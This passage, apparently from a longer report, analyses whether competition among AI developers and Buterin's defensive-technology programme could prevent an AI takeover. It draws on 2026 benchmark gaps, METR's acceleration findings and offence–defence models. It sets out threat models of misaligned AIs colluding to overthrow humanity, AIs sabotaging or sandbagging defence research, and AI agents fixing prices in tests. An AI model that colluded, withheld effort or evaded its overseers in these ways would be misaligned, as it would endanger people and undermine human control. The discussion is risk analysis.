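At time 1 the formula gives the leader infinite capability, which is impossible. A real system would run short of chips, electricity or good ideas first, and the outcome depends on when that happens. If the leader stalls at 10, the follower is about half as capable and soon catches up. If the leader stalls at 100, it is for a time twelve times as capable as the follower.

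The follower's delay, by contrast, never changes. The follower reaches both 10 and 100 about 0.11 time units after the leader does. Exponential growth also produces a constant delay. So if one developer stays exactly three months behind another for years, we can't conclude that the balance between them is stable. We also need to know how much the leader can achieve in three months.

Starting both systems ten years later changes none of the numbers in the table. A later arrival would help here only if people used the extra years to change something, such as the size of the initial gap.

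In Buterin's worst case, a developer suddenly discovers an improvement that multiplies its computing power by 100. If capability rose in proportion, a lead of 1.11 to 1 would become 111 to 1 overnight, and the developer could use its added capability to find the next improvement before anyone else. Buterin asked whether developers in such an unpredictable race would really "stay within sight of each other".

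Followers could stay close to the leader for two reasons. They can learn from the leader by hiring its staff, reading its papers and studying its products, which the table doesn't account for. Research may also get harder as AI improves. If each system grew at a rate equal to the square root of its capability, the leader would be only 1.02 times as capable as the follower by time 10. The balance premise therefore depends heavily on whether AI gets better at solving the remaining problems faster than those problems get harder.

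### The gaps between developers in 2026

Public test results from 2026 mostly support Sacks. Artificial Analysis' *Recent open weights model launches* (2026) gives scores for April 30 on an index that combines many tests. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 led with 60, and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 each scored 57. Kimi K2.6 and MiMo V2.5 Pro, two Chinese models whose weights anyone can download, each scored 54.

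A three-point gap on an index is hard to interpret, so several researchers measure the gap in time. For each open-weight model, Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, counts the days between the release of the first publicly available closed model that scored at least as well and the release of the open model's weights. Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights Moonshot released on November 4, matched a Claude model that had come out 64 days earlier. No open model had beaten Kimi by December 3, so the lag had grown to 93 days. The best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

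Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) uses METR's measurements of the length of tasks AI can complete. Its September edition estimates that open models were about 4.4 months behind closed ones, which could therefore handle tasks 1.74 times as long. *How far behind is open-source AI?* tracks the lag on Artificial Analysis's index, where it peaked at nearly ten months around the end of 2024.

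| What was measured | How far open models were behind |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3, the widest gap in *How far behind is open-source AI?* | 9.8 months |
| DeepSeek-R1 at release, by Raschka's measure | 130 days |
| Kimi K3 at release, by Raschka's measure | 95 days |
| Length of tasks, Mozilla's estimate for September 2026 | 4.4 months |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro at release, by Raschka's measure | 64 days |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro on December 3, 2026, by Raschka's measure | 93 days |

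Mozilla also estimates that the length of tasks open models can handle doubles every 3.9 months, compared with 5.5 months for closed models. If both trends continued, open models would catch up in about eleven months, the opposite of what Buterin feared. Moonshot has come this close with "far, far fewer resources" than Anthropic and OpenAI, according to the newsletter Interconnects, so a big advantage in resources doesn't always produce a big lead in capability.

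The true gaps may be wider. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, warn against using one set of benchmarks to compare models from different years, because every benchmark reflects the period in which it was made. Once the best models have nearly solved a test, for example, it can no longer show how far ahead they are. The gap also varies by skill. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, found that the best open model at computer security tasks, GLM-5.3, matched the scores the leading closed models had reached six or seven months earlier. An AI system trying to escape human control would probably need to be good at hacking, so this gap matters more to the balance premise than the average gap does.

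Developers also have models they haven't released. Raschka notes that developers may have reached a given score privately before the public saw it. A balance has to hold among the strongest systems in existence, and an unreleased model could be well ahead of any in these comparisons.

Two owners of equally capable models can still have unequal power, because one may be able to run far more copies. A university that downloads Kimi K3.1 Pro might run a few hundred copies, while a company with its own data centres could run millions. Open weights stop the leading developers from monopolising a skill, but they don't give others the chips needed to use it on a large scale.

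### Is the leader speeding up?

For eleven weeks between August and October 2026, METR looked for signs of faster growth inside Anthropic. Its staff studied internal data on test results, computing power and staffing, and interviewed about fifteen employees. They concluded that Anthropic was improving its models at about twice its earlier pace, at least on tasks with clear answers. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) leaves this qualification out of its summary, which matters because progress on well-defined tasks may not carry over to messier work.

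Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR's main evidence was Anthropic's own version of an index that combines many benchmarks. Scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other analyses of the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included other developers' models, the figure fell to 1.4. To explain the difference, METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or that its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' are.

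METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the current speed-up, though it thought other factors had mattered more in late 2025. It was confident that faster growth in computing power wasn't the explanation. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

Outsiders can't check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative. Anthropic said it removed confidential information that "could accelerate other AI developers". This is slight evidence against the balance premise, since a company that hides its methods for this reason presumably believes its rivals haven't discovered them. In a companion report, *Review of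 the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that its July models posed little risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research.

The same lag in days means a larger gap in capability when the leader improves faster. If the leader now improves at 1.9 times its old pace, Kimi K3.1 Pro's 64-day lag equals about 122 days of progress at the old pace. DeepSeek-R1 was 130 days behind when it came out in January 2025, so the capability gap would have barely changed even though the lag in days has halved. With METR's lower figure of 1.4, the 64 days equal about 90, and open models would have gained ground. The comparison is rough because Raschka and METR used different indexes.

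By contrast, Google DeepMind reported in October 2026 that its internal index of capability had risen at a steady rate, even though AI wrote most of its production code, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*. People still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. The company credited an unusually high score by its Gemini 4 Argon model to more computing power and organisational investment. But in an interview published on November 29, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the laboratory's leaders, called AI's help in building its own successors a major factor in recent gains, according to The News International.

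Both companies could be right about themselves. That would make a balance harder to maintain, because if one developer kept up 1.9 times the old pace for a year while another stayed at the old pace, the first would gain nearly eleven months of progress, measured at the old pace, on the second. No gap that large had appeared in the public rankings by December. A single rise in the growth rate doesn't show that growth is following the steep curve in the table, because it could equally be the start of a faster exponential. METR would need to see the rate keep rising as the models improve to tell the two apart.

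### Is a six-month lead too long?

Buterin relied more on a balance among AI systems in 2025 than he had in 2023. In his reply to AI 2027, he argued that if the world's strongest AI could cover the land with factories by 2030, the second-strongest could equip buildings against a biological attack. He thought defence was unrealistic only if one actor got very far ahead and nobody else even partly kept up. He therefore wanted capable AI to spread widely, but he didn't think this made it good to speed up the most advanced models, even open ones.

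Kokotajlo (2025), the scenario's lead author, replied to him the next day in *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*. He accepted that a rival company with a friendly AI could foil any particular attack if it prepared carefully, but he expected the leading company to have merged with its rivals or driven them out of business by then. He also thought that during a fast takeoff even a six-month lead would probably be too big for a rival to counter, because the stronger AI could think of a plan the weaker one had missed, or sabotage its defences.

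Tom Davidson, who studies the risk of AI takeovers, disagreed. He argued that factories and other physical infrastructure take years to build, so a friendly AI that arrives six months late still has time to interfere. If he is right, people would be much safer even if only one laboratory solved alignment, and governments would have a good reason not to merge the laboratories into a single project.

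A six-month lead matters more when capability is growing faster. Mozilla estimates that closed models' task length doubles every 5.5 months. If capability doubles at that rate, a six-month lead makes the leader about 2.1 times as capable. If it doubles every month, the leader is 64 times as capable. Davidson's argument is strongest if taking over requires an army of robots, which somebody has to build, and weaker if an AI can win by persuading officials and breaking into computers. In Kokotajlo's scenario, the misaligned AI has already won the trust of its company and the US government, so they approve much of the building.

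Kokotajlo said he would be more optimistic if several American companies stayed within three months of the leader even during the takeoff. The best open model was about three months behind in December 2026, and in April the top American companies were separated by only three index points. His condition looks achievable now, but nobody has tested it during the kind of takeoff he describes.

He added that at least one of those companies would need an aligned AI, which he thought unlikely. He expected the extra work of making an AI system trustworthy to set a company back by more than three months. Competition would then eliminate the company that the balance depends on. Buterin could reply that this is another reason to slow everyone down together. Kokotajlo would probably agree, since he wants countries to regulate the most advanced AI jointly. He also shares Buterin's worry about relying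 entirely on one dominant AI.

### Would rival systems join forces?

Even perfectly matched rivals might not protect anyone else. In the late eighteenth century, Russia, Prussia and Austria each wanted to stop the others from growing too strong. They kept the balance of power among themselves by dividing up Poland, which ceased to exist as a state in 1795.

Lukas Finnveden, another researcher, raised a similar concern in the discussion of Kokotajlo's post. If there are several misaligned superintelligences and no aligned one, he argued, they will probably have both the motive and the ability to overthrow humanity together and "divide the spoils".

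Having many developers helps only if they don't all make the same mistake. Suppose that four laboratories each have a 50% chance of building a misaligned AI. If their chances are independent, all four fail about 6% of the time, but if failure depends entirely on one flaw in a method they all use, all four fail 50% of the time. The alignment researcher Abram Demski thought the second case was closer to the truth. He wrote that even hundreds of leading companies would all train AI with similar methods on similar data. Srinivasan's picture of AIs shaped by different cultures would be more reassuring if those cultures also trained them differently.

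Davidson asked why misaligned AIs would side with each other when they could side with people. Only one would need to report the rest, and people could offer it a reward. People also have courts and contracts that they are committed to upholding. An AI plotting a coup would be breaking laws and lying to its owners, so its fellow plotters would find it hard to trust its promises. He pointed out that revolutionaries often turn on one another after they win.

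How much people would have to offer in such a deal depends on what the AI wants. Suppose that three AIs have a 50% chance of taking over, would share the world's resources equally if they succeeded, and would get nothing if they failed. An AI that values resources in proportion to their amount would want at least a sixth of the world's resources to betray the others. An AI that values each extra unit less than the last would accept less. For example, if the value it places on resources grows with their square root, a twelfth would be enough. But if the three are 95% sure of winning, the first AI would want about 32% and the second about 30%. People would therefore do better to make their offer early, while the AIs are still unsure that a takeover would succeed.

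Finnveden supported offering deals to AIs but didn't think the deals would reliably prevent a takeover. He doubted people would credibly offer a large share of all future resources, even to save themselves. He also thought the AIs would find ways to communicate, and that at some level of capability people could no longer judge which AI was telling the truth about the others. He expected AIs plotting a takeover to get around their distrust of one another by ensuring that each kept some bargaining power afterwards. Another participant, Thane Ruthenis, was even more pessimistic, arguing that people couldn't enforce an agreement with a superintelligence once it no longer needed them.

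Davidson conceded that superintelligent AIs would probably get better at making useful deals, while people might well fail to make them. He still thought that a few people could make a worthwhile offer without waiting for all of humanity. Finnveden agreed that this might work for an AI with modest wants, which might settle for a large bitcoin wallet. But he thought some government would have to take part if the AI wanted legal rights or the means to defend itself.

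The remaining disagreement is therefore about how much the AIs want, how soon people make an offer, and whether people can still check an informer's claims. Davidson hoped for evidence that people could understand, such as records of an AI trying to copy itself out of its developer's computers. Finnveden noted that governments might also buy military AI from several companies, so that no single system controlled all the weapons. He liked the idea but warned that systems from different companies could still all be misaligned.

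Experiments have shown AI agents colluding, but only for small stakes. In the vending-machine tests, agents repeatedly fixed prices with their competitors, though GPT-5.5 refused every such offer in the June runs. These results count against the idea that AI systems will oppose each other just because they are rivals. They are weak evidence about a joint takeover, because an agent that fixes prices may be pursuing the profit its owner asked for. The refusals are mildly encouraging, since one agent that won't cooperate can undercut a cartel. But to stop a coup, a system would have to warn people as well as refuse to join, and they would have to believe the warning.

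### Ethereum's experience with balance

Buterin has tried to keep power balanced in a real system. Ethereum runs on many computers, whose owners choose among several programs called clients. Separate teams write these clients. If most of the network depends on one client, a bug in it can disrupt everyone, so Ethereum's community tried to keep any one client from being used by more than half of the network.

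In *My techno-optimism* he reports that the share of the leading client, Prysm, fell from above 70% to under 45%. He counts this as a partial success but stresses that it happened because people noticed the problem, argued about it and persuaded others to switch, not through an "automatic market process". He compares the effort to the old libertarian hope that social pressure could do the work of an antitrust regulator.

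In email, by contrast, a few large providers now dominate. Anyone may run a mail server, but spam blocking has made it very hard for a newcomer to get messages delivered. Buterin adds that many ordinary markets have turned out to be natural monopolies. An accelerationist who expects speed alone to prevent concentration has to explain why AI, which needs enormous data centres, would become less concentrated than email.

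Ethereum was also an easier case than AI will be. Prysm couldn't rewrite itself to win back users, its developers had no reason to want the whole network to depend on them, and switching to another client was far easier than building a rival to a leading AI company. Most importantly, people were still in charge and could correct the imbalance once they saw it. Buterin fears that the strongest AI could pull ahead by improving itself, and that once AIs are more powerful than humans, no outside force could restore the balance.

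He has kept looking for such forces. In an essay from December 2025, he named the state, corporations and an uncontrolled civil society as three centres of power that people both need and fear, according to ForkLog's *Buterin Proposes ‘Adversarial Interoperability’ Strategy to Combat Monopolies*. Adversarial interoperability means making products that work with a dominant company's service without its permission, so that customers can leave without losing everything they have there. This could weaken an AI company's hold on its users, but it wouldn't do much about a model the company hasn't released.

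Buterin's last doubt, which he raised in 2023, applies even if the balance holds and polytheistic AI works as its supporters hope. Superintelligent AIs could check one another for centuries and still make every important decision among themselves, leaving humans as their pets. Under the definition used here, that outcome would be a catastrophe if people could never regain control. Avoiding it would require some of the AIs to act on people's behalf and remain strong enough that the others could not ignore them, so people would need to solve alignment for at least those systems.

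## Test the claim that defensive technology can keep ahead of attack

If people were harder to hurt, they would have less need for AI systems to be friendly. Buterin's d/acc is a programme for making people harder to hurt, and it would protect them from one another as well as from machines.

### The four fields of d/acc

In *My techno-optimism*, Buterin divides defence into four fields: physical, biological, computer and information. Physical defence covers large threats such as tanks, and biological defence covers small ones such as viruses. The other two fields differ in how easily reasonable people can agree on who is attacking. Computer defence covers attacks where they agree easily, such as the theft of money from a digital wallet. Information defence helps people judge cases where they often disagree, such as whether a news story is misinformation.

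Even in physical defence, Buterin is more interested in supplies than weapons, because he expects disrupted trade to cause most deaths in a nuclear war. In his 2024 interview with Wiblin, *Vitalik Buterin on defensive acceleration and how to regulate AI*, he imagined every village having its own solar power and growing more of its own food. He was wary of military technology, warning that an engineer might start building weapons to help Ukraine and find a year later that a very different war had begun in Gaza.

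One of his favourite examples of information defence is Community Notes, which lets users of X attach corrections to misleading posts. Its algorithm favours notes that people across the political spectrum approve of, so no official has to decide what is true.

### Mountains and free government

Buterin also has a political reason for wanting defence to be easy. Switzerland gives its cantons a lot of power and settles major questions by referendum, and he thinks this was possible partly because its mountains are hard to invade. He makes the same argument about Zomia, the highlands of Southeast Asia, where the anthropologist James C. Scott described communities that lived for centuries without a state. On the open Eurasian steppe, by contrast, people had to conquer others or risk being conquered themselves. Buterin argues that when attack is easy, frightened people give lasting power to whoever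 can protect them.

These examples are suggestive, but Buterin chose them to fit his argument, and mountains have sheltered warlords too. Castles made defence easy in medieval Europe, but mostly for the lords who owned them. Buterin accepted this in January 2025, when he wrote that he wanted defence like Switzerland's, not feudal lords'. So it matters who controls a defence. An air filter that anyone can buy and repair would suit d/acc better than a shield that only a ministry can operate.

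A defensive lead can also be temporary. The Mohists, a school of thinkers in ancient China, helped cities build better walls, which reduced the toll of invasions until attackers developed better siege weapons.

### Choosing which technologies come first

Bostrom set out the idea behind d/acc in *Superintelligence*, according to *Differential technology development preprint on the concept*, a forum post by Jonas Sandbrink, Hamish Hobbs and three colleagues. In the preprint, *Differential technology development* (2022), they propose delaying technologies that increase a risk and bringing forward those that reduce it. A risk-reducing technology might defend against a dangerous one, make it safer to use or replace it, as solar panels can replace coal. The approach works only if people can foresee what a technology will do and can change when it arrives, and they conclude that both are sometimes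 possible. They published a peer-reviewed version in 2024 as *Risk-sensitive innovation*.

It is hard to foresee whether a technology will be used to defend or to attack. Michael Nielsen (2023), in *Notes on Vitalik Buterin's techno-optimism*, points out that many countries describe their nuclear weapons as defensive, and that a government could kill people by withholding a vaccine. Buterin admits that many cases are unclear but thinks the distinction between defensive and offensive technology is still useful, just as the idea of freedom is useful even though people argue about what counts as free. His view is reasonable for clean air, which is very hard to use against anyone, but the distinction helps less with an AI system that finds software flaws, because people can use the same system to repair a program or break into it.

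Buterin adds the condition that defences shouldn't depend on giving more power to a central authority. In 2025 he described what happens when people drop part of the programme. Supporters of decentralised e/acc spread technology widely without asking whether it helps attackers, so they risk either a catastrophe or the rise of a permanent protector. Others accept central control for the sake of safety. Bostrom has described an extreme version in which everyone wears a "freedom tag" that streams sound and video to a monitoring system. Buterin objects that the danger often comes from the centre, as when the World Health Organization was slow to acknowledge that Covid was airborne. A third group would slow technology down, which he thinks forgoes enormous benefits and rewards whoever cheats.

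### How the balance changes with scale

Political scientists developed the theory of the offence-defence balance to explain why some periods are more warlike than others. They often express the balance as a ratio. If an attacker must spend $3 million to overcome a defender who spends $1 million, the ratio is three to one. Many historians think European governments misjudged the balance before the First World War, failing to see how much machine guns and barbed wire favoured the defender.

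*How does the offense-defense balance scale?* (Garfinkel and Dafoe, 2019) shows that the balance often changes when both sides double their spending, whereas a fixed ratio implies that it stays the same. In the paper's model of an invasion, the attacker can strike at any of several points, and the defender doesn't know which.

Suppose a border has ten crossing points, each with room for 1,000 soldiers a side, and one defender behind cover can stop two attackers. If each side has 1,000 soldiers, the defender puts 100 at every crossing, the attacker sends everyone to one, and 800 get through. With 2,000 on each side, the attacker fills two crossings and gets 1,200 through. But with 5,000 on each side, the defender has 500 at every crossing, enough to stop 1,000 attackers, so nobody gets through. Doubling only the attacker's army to 10,000 wouldn't help, because even if the attacker filled all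 ten crossings, the 500 defenders at each could still stop the 1,000 attackers they faced.

Garfinkel and Dafoe find the same pattern in computer security. Their model has a fixed number of software flaws, which attackers and defenders discover at random. The attacker can use only the flaws that the defender has missed. For a program with 100 flaws, their formula gives these results:

| Flaws the defender finds | Flaws left for an attacker who works equally hard | Flaws left for an attacker who works twice as hard |
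|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9 | 18 |
| 50 | 25 | 50 |
| 75 | 19 | 25 |
| 90 | 9 | 10 |
| 99 | 1 | 1 |
| 100 | 0 | 0 |

More effort on both sides helps the attacker until the defender has found half the flaws, and then it helps the defender. The last rows support Buterin most, because a much stronger attacker gains almost nothing once the defender has found nearly all the flaws. But an attacker may need only one flaw to break in, so a defender who has found 99% of them could still fail. The model also leaves out the new flaws that developers add as they keep writing code. On the other hand, if both sides use similar AI tools, they will tend to find the same flaws, which favours the defender.

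Defenders don't always catch up. If a ship fires one interceptor at each incoming missile and each interceptor works 90% of the time, ten missiles produce one hit on average, and 1,000 produce 100. The ship would be safe only if it could fill the sky with interceptors, and Garfinkel and Dafoe doubt this is possible because the interceptors would get in one another's way. Defence eventually wins if the defender can cover every route and full coverage stops an attack.

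These results concern whether attacks succeed, which doesn't settle whether people are better off. *You don't understand the offense-defense balance pt 1* argues that the academic literature largely contradicts defensive acceleration. Missile defences, for example, can make war more likely, because a country that feels safe from retaliation has less to deter it from striking first. The post makes a partial exception for AI and a larger one for biotechnology. Even in biology, a government that had protected only its own people might be more willing to release a germ, which is a good reason for Buterin to insist on vaccines that anybody can make.

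Improving defences could at first leave very exposed states worse off, if the model in *The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy* is right. In the model, two states choose how heavily to arm and whether to attack. They do best when defence has a large advantage. They do worst when offence has a moderate advantage, because they then need large armies to deter each other and fight large wars when deterrence fails. The model is less relevant to an AI whose goal is to remove people altogether.

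Some optimists point out that the rate of deaths in war shows no clear long-run trend, even though weapons have improved for centuries. *Thoughts on “The Offense-Defense Balance Rarely Changes”* objects that deaths in conflict don't measure the balance between offense and defense. Nuclear weapons, for example, made it much easier to destroy a city, but fear of retaliation has kept governments from using them since 1945.

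### Buterin's reply to AI 2027

In July 2025, Buterin argued that d/acc defenses might stop even the AI in Kokotajlo's scenario, AI 2027, from killing everyone. In the ending where humanity dies, an AI called Consensus-1 controls the world and spends about three months covering the land with factories and solar panels. In mid-2030 it secretly infects almost everyone with engineered diseases, triggers them with a chemical spray and sends drones after the survivors.

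Buterin mainly objects that in the scenario the leading AI gains vast new powers while everyone else's defences barely improve. Yet people in the same scenario cure cancer and even ageing by 2029. He thinks a world with medicine that good would probably have wearable devices that could make and inject treatments for new infections.

Kokotajlo denied that there was a contradiction. He argued that with the leading companies' rivals gone, misaligned AIs would develop nearly all the new technology, so there would be astonishing medicine but nobody independent of them to turn it into a defence.

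### The transmission sum

Buterin also makes an argument that depends much less on future inventions. He estimates that cleaner air could reduce the spread of airborne disease by a factor of four. Tests with immediate results could reduce it by another factor of three, because infected people would know to stay at home. Even a crude boost to the immune defences of the nose and lungs might reduce it by a further factor of 1.5. Together, the three measures could reduce spread by a factor of 18.

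A person with measles infects 12 to 18 others if nobody is immune. Dividing by 18 brings this down to between 0.67 and 1. Below 1, each group of patients infects a smaller group and the outbreak dies out. At exactly 1 it neither grows nor shrinks, so Buterin's figures would only just keep an outbreak of the most infectious measles from growing. The same is true of the imaginary "super plague" from his 2024 interview, which spreads to 18 people per case and kills 45% of those infected.

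The calculation assumes that the measures reach every place where the disease spreads. If they cover only half of transmission, the other half continues as before, and total transmission falls to 0.5 + 0.5 ÷ 18, or about 53% of its old level. That is a reduction by a factor of about 1.9 instead of 18. The table shows how many people each patient would infect at different levels of coverage. The first disease listed is about as infectious as the original strain of Covid.

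| Share of transmission covered | Disease that starts at 3 | Disease that starts at 12 | Disease that starts at 18 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.6 | 6.3 | 9.5 |
| 80% | 0.7 | 2.9 | 4.4 |
| 95% | 0.3 | 1.2 | 1.9 |
| 100% | 0.2 | 0.7 | 1.0 |

A disease like early Covid would die out with about 71% coverage, while one in which each case initially infects 12 people would need 97%. As with Garfinkel and Dafoe's border, the defence becomes decisive only when the gaps are nearly closed. Private homes are an obvious gap, since office filters don't stop a disease spreading within a family at home.

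Partial coverage could still slow an outbreak a lot. If each patient infects 18 others and nobody is immune, a single case leads to about 1.9 million new cases in the fifth round of infection. With 95% coverage, it leads to about 22. Doctors could use the extra time to identify the disease and make a vaccine.

An AI attacker could avoid some of these defences by releasing a germ in thousands of places at once, so that it depended less on spreading from person to person. Buterin answers that sensors able to read unfamiliar genetic sequences would make a release hard to hide. Ordinary PCR tests detect only sequences that scientists already know. He admits that his figures don't cover mosquito-sized drones or mirror life (organisms built from mirror images of the molecules in ordinary life), but he doubts that either could kill everyone suddenly.

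He hopes that a good chance of partial failure would deter an AI that already had a lot to lose, though he doesn't promise that people would win such a war. Suppose the AI could get 60% of what it wants without fighting, everything if it attacked and won, and nothing if it attacked and lost. It would attack only if it thought its chance of winning was above 60%. Defences that cut this chance from 90% to 50% would deter it, even though they would fail half the time if it attacked anyway. However, the AI might wait for better odds, or weaken the defences first.

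Deterrence of this kind could prevent extinction without returning control to people. Kokotajlo accepted that countermeasures might stop a sudden, decisive attack, but not that they would stop Consensus-1 from winning a war. He argued that France could have a power grid that no AI could hack and still lose to an army of robots built by American and Chinese industry. Permanent AI rule over the survivors would still be a catastrophe in the sense used here.

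### Three preconditions

Buterin says his defences will save more than a few enthusiasts only if three conditions hold. The first is that local authorities, whether human or AI, control physical security and don't all answer to Consensus-1. He thinks this may or may not happen, because governments might all come to depend on one supplier, such as the data company Palantir, or might choose open systems that local people can run. Finnveden doubts that local police would be a match for a national army run by AI.

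His second condition is that Consensus-1 can't hack everyone's defences and switch them off. Buterin expects defenders to win eventually, though many security experts think attackers will always find a way in. He argues that if everyone has an excellent AI bug-finder, developers can run it before release and leave no bugs for attackers to find. He expects bugs to remain in unimportant software and in programs whose purpose is hard to specify, but not in the code that keeps people alive. He also wants chips people can inspect. If millions of superintelligent AIs can't produce secure code, he adds, then superintelligence must be weaker than the scenario assumes.

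That last argument works only if some of those AIs are working for the defenders. Buterin's evidence that software is improving is also thin, because it includes a trend line from a survey of bug rates that he had an OpenAI research tool compile. By October 2026 he was more worried about cryptography, which protects digital money and private messages. Ishtiaque (2026), in *AI Could Weaken Ethereum Security as Cryptographic Risks Grow, Vitalik Buterin Warns*, reports his warning that advances in AI could weaken it. A program with no bugs can still depend on a cryptographic method that somebody learns to break, and one mathematical discovery could expose every system that uses that method.

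The third condition is that no single AI controls what people read and hear so completely that nobody wants to defend themselves. Buterin thinks people will resist manipulation better if they get information from many sources and have their own AI to warn them about deception, which could be somewhat less capable than the AI trying to fool them. Not everyone would need one before a crisis, because politicians, officials and key company staff would make most of the important decisions. Kokotajlo replied that in his scenario nobody learns how to make an AI loyal to its user, so officials would have no adviser they could trust. A personal AI can therefore meet the third condition only if people have solved alignment for it.

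### If the attacker builds the defences

Demski extended this objection to the other technologies. In AI 2027, all the best AIs are allied with each other, and people would rely on them to design the sensors, vaccines and secure software. If one of these inventions threatened the takeover, the AIs could fail to produce it or could produce a poor version. Demski also thought it was a mistake to rebut particular takeover plans, since a superintelligence would probably find a better one.

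Davidson thought people might notice the sabotage. Employees could ask the AI for its 50 most promising ideas for defence and have human experts write their own 50. If the experts had an excellent idea that the AI left out, that would suggest it was holding back, and the company could train it to stop. He hoped the AI would then stop holding back in other work too. But he thought the company in the scenario was unlikely to take so much trouble, and he wasn't sure how much the test would help.

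Kokotajlo didn't think the evidence would be clear enough. An AI could run many impressive defence projects and neglect only the few that would stop it, and employees would disagree about whether this was sinister. He compared this to OpenAI's situation. Outside experts could probably list ten reforms that would keep the company from gaining too much power, but few people treat their absence as proof of bad intentions. Finnveden replied that a company's whole staff would have much more influence over its AI than a few campaigners have over OpenAI. Kokotajlo agreed, but expected the company's leaders to trust the AI and only a few junior employees to be suspicious.

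This objection is much stronger against a wearable vaccine printer that only an AI could design than against defences that people already understand. Engineers can make air filters and ultraviolet lamps today and measure whether they work, without help from a superintelligence.

### Defences that come too late

Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers to warn about superintelligence, doubts that people will build defences in time, even those they understand. He hadn't yet read Buterin's essay when he asked why nobody had built an AI to talk people out of chatbot-encouraged delusions before they became a problem. He added that even Covid hadn't led governments to stop risky virus research or invest heavily in preventing the next pandemic.

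Buterin himself complained in his 2024 interview that, after Covid, work on vaccines had stalled and hardly anyone was cleaning indoor air, although he thought many such measures needed at most $5 billion of public money and no coercion. An economy as fast as the one in AI 2027 could, as he argues, quickly equip its buildings to clean the air. But the obstacle after Covid was mostly a lack of interest, which faster factories wouldn't remove.

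Nielsen traces the problem to incentives. Safety is a public good. People benefit from it whether or not they pay, so markets supply too little of it. He notes that the makers of Covid vaccines captured almost none of the value they created, and asks how d/acc would change this. Buterin has since suggested making the owners of computers and laboratories legally liable if an AI takes over their equipment and uses it to cause a disaster. This would give them a reason to buy better security. Buterin has also designed a system for funding open projects in which human jurors judge a small sample and competing AI models extend those judgments to the rest. Both proposals address Nielsen's question, but liability would do little about armies, which Buterin considers the most likely source of a disaster.

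### No second try

Societies usually improve their defences after something goes wrong. Nielsen describes how people responded to acid rain and the ozone hole with treaties and new technology, and he sees d/acc as a way of strengthening this habit. But responding after the fact works only if people survive the first disaster.

A defence that stops 99% of attacks has only a 37% chance of stopping 100 in a row. Three layers that each stop 90% of attacks will together stop 99.9% if they fail independently, which raises the chance of stopping all 100 to about 90%. But if all three run on software with the same flaw, an attacker who finds it can get through all three at once. Buterin's condition about hacking therefore matters for disease control as well as for computers.

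Some inventions that people can imagine would defeat any number of layers of defence. Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most so far have been beneficial, but one might be a black ball, which destroys the civilisation that draws it. Nielsen calls such inventions "recipes for ruin" if they are also easy to make, and he thinks we can survive them only by never learning them. He finds d/acc very sensible if no such recipes exist, but if they do, he considers it a good start that leaves the central problem unsolved.

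### Armour and pursuit

Buterin wants defenders to "armor the sheep" more and hunt the wolves less, because finding every possible attacker takes constant surveillance, and a powerful AI could take over the surveillance system and use it against people. Kokotajlo also prefers armour where it works, but he pointed out that societies deal with murder by catching murderers, since nobody can wear body armour all day. He thinks people likewise can't protect themselves against a misaligned superintelligence, so they must make sure that the strongest AIs are aligned.

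The two are closer than this suggests. In 2023 Buterin had used the same example, writing that he didn't want a world where everyone wore body armour. As well as defensive technology, he would consider fitting industrial AI chips with a lock that stops them unless three international bodies approve their use every week. If an AI began to behave dangerously, any one of those bodies could withhold its approval and give people time to strengthen their defences. But the lock would restrain only the chips that had it, so the scheme would also need a form of pursuit, with inspectors looking for data centres that didn't comply.

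## Check the defence claim against computer security and disease control

A defence protects people only after someone has found the weakness, made a remedy and installed it wherever the weakness exists. AI has made it much faster to find weaknesses in software and faster to write repairs, but getting the repairs installed still takes months.

### A contest with known answers

In August 2025, DARPA, the US military's research agency, held the final of its AI Cyber Challenge, a two-year contest for automated systems that find and repair software flaws. The organisers planted 63 flaws in real programs with 54 million lines of code. DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025) reports that the seven teams' systems together found 54 of them, or 86%, and repaired 43, or 68%. In the semifinal a year earlier, teams had found 37% and repaired 25%. In the final,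 repairs took 45 minutes on average, and each task cost about $152. (Early news reports gave lower percentages because DARPA had miscounted the planted flaws as 70.)

The systems also found 18 flaws that nobody had planted. They repaired 11 of the 12 in Java programs, according to CyberScoop, but none of the six in C, an older language used for much of the software that other programs depend on.

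The organisers could count the flaws the systems missed only because they had planted them. Nobody knows how many flaws ordinary software contains, so the 18 real ones the systems found might be most of those present or a tiny fraction. The contest also didn't test whether organisations such as hospitals would install the repairs, because a team's task ended when it submitted one. DARPA arranged for all seven teams to publish their systems for defenders to use, so attackers can download them too.

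### Giving defenders a head start

On April 7, 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model so good at hacking that the company didn't release it to the public. Through Project Glasswing, it gave the model to about 50 organisations that build or maintain important software. IAPS's *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape* calls this a "differential access program". The program fits d/acc's aim of putting defence first, but not its aim of spreading power, because one company decided who got the protection.

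Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that the partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws after a month. Mozilla found and fixed 271 in one version of Firefox, over ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version with an older Anthropic model.

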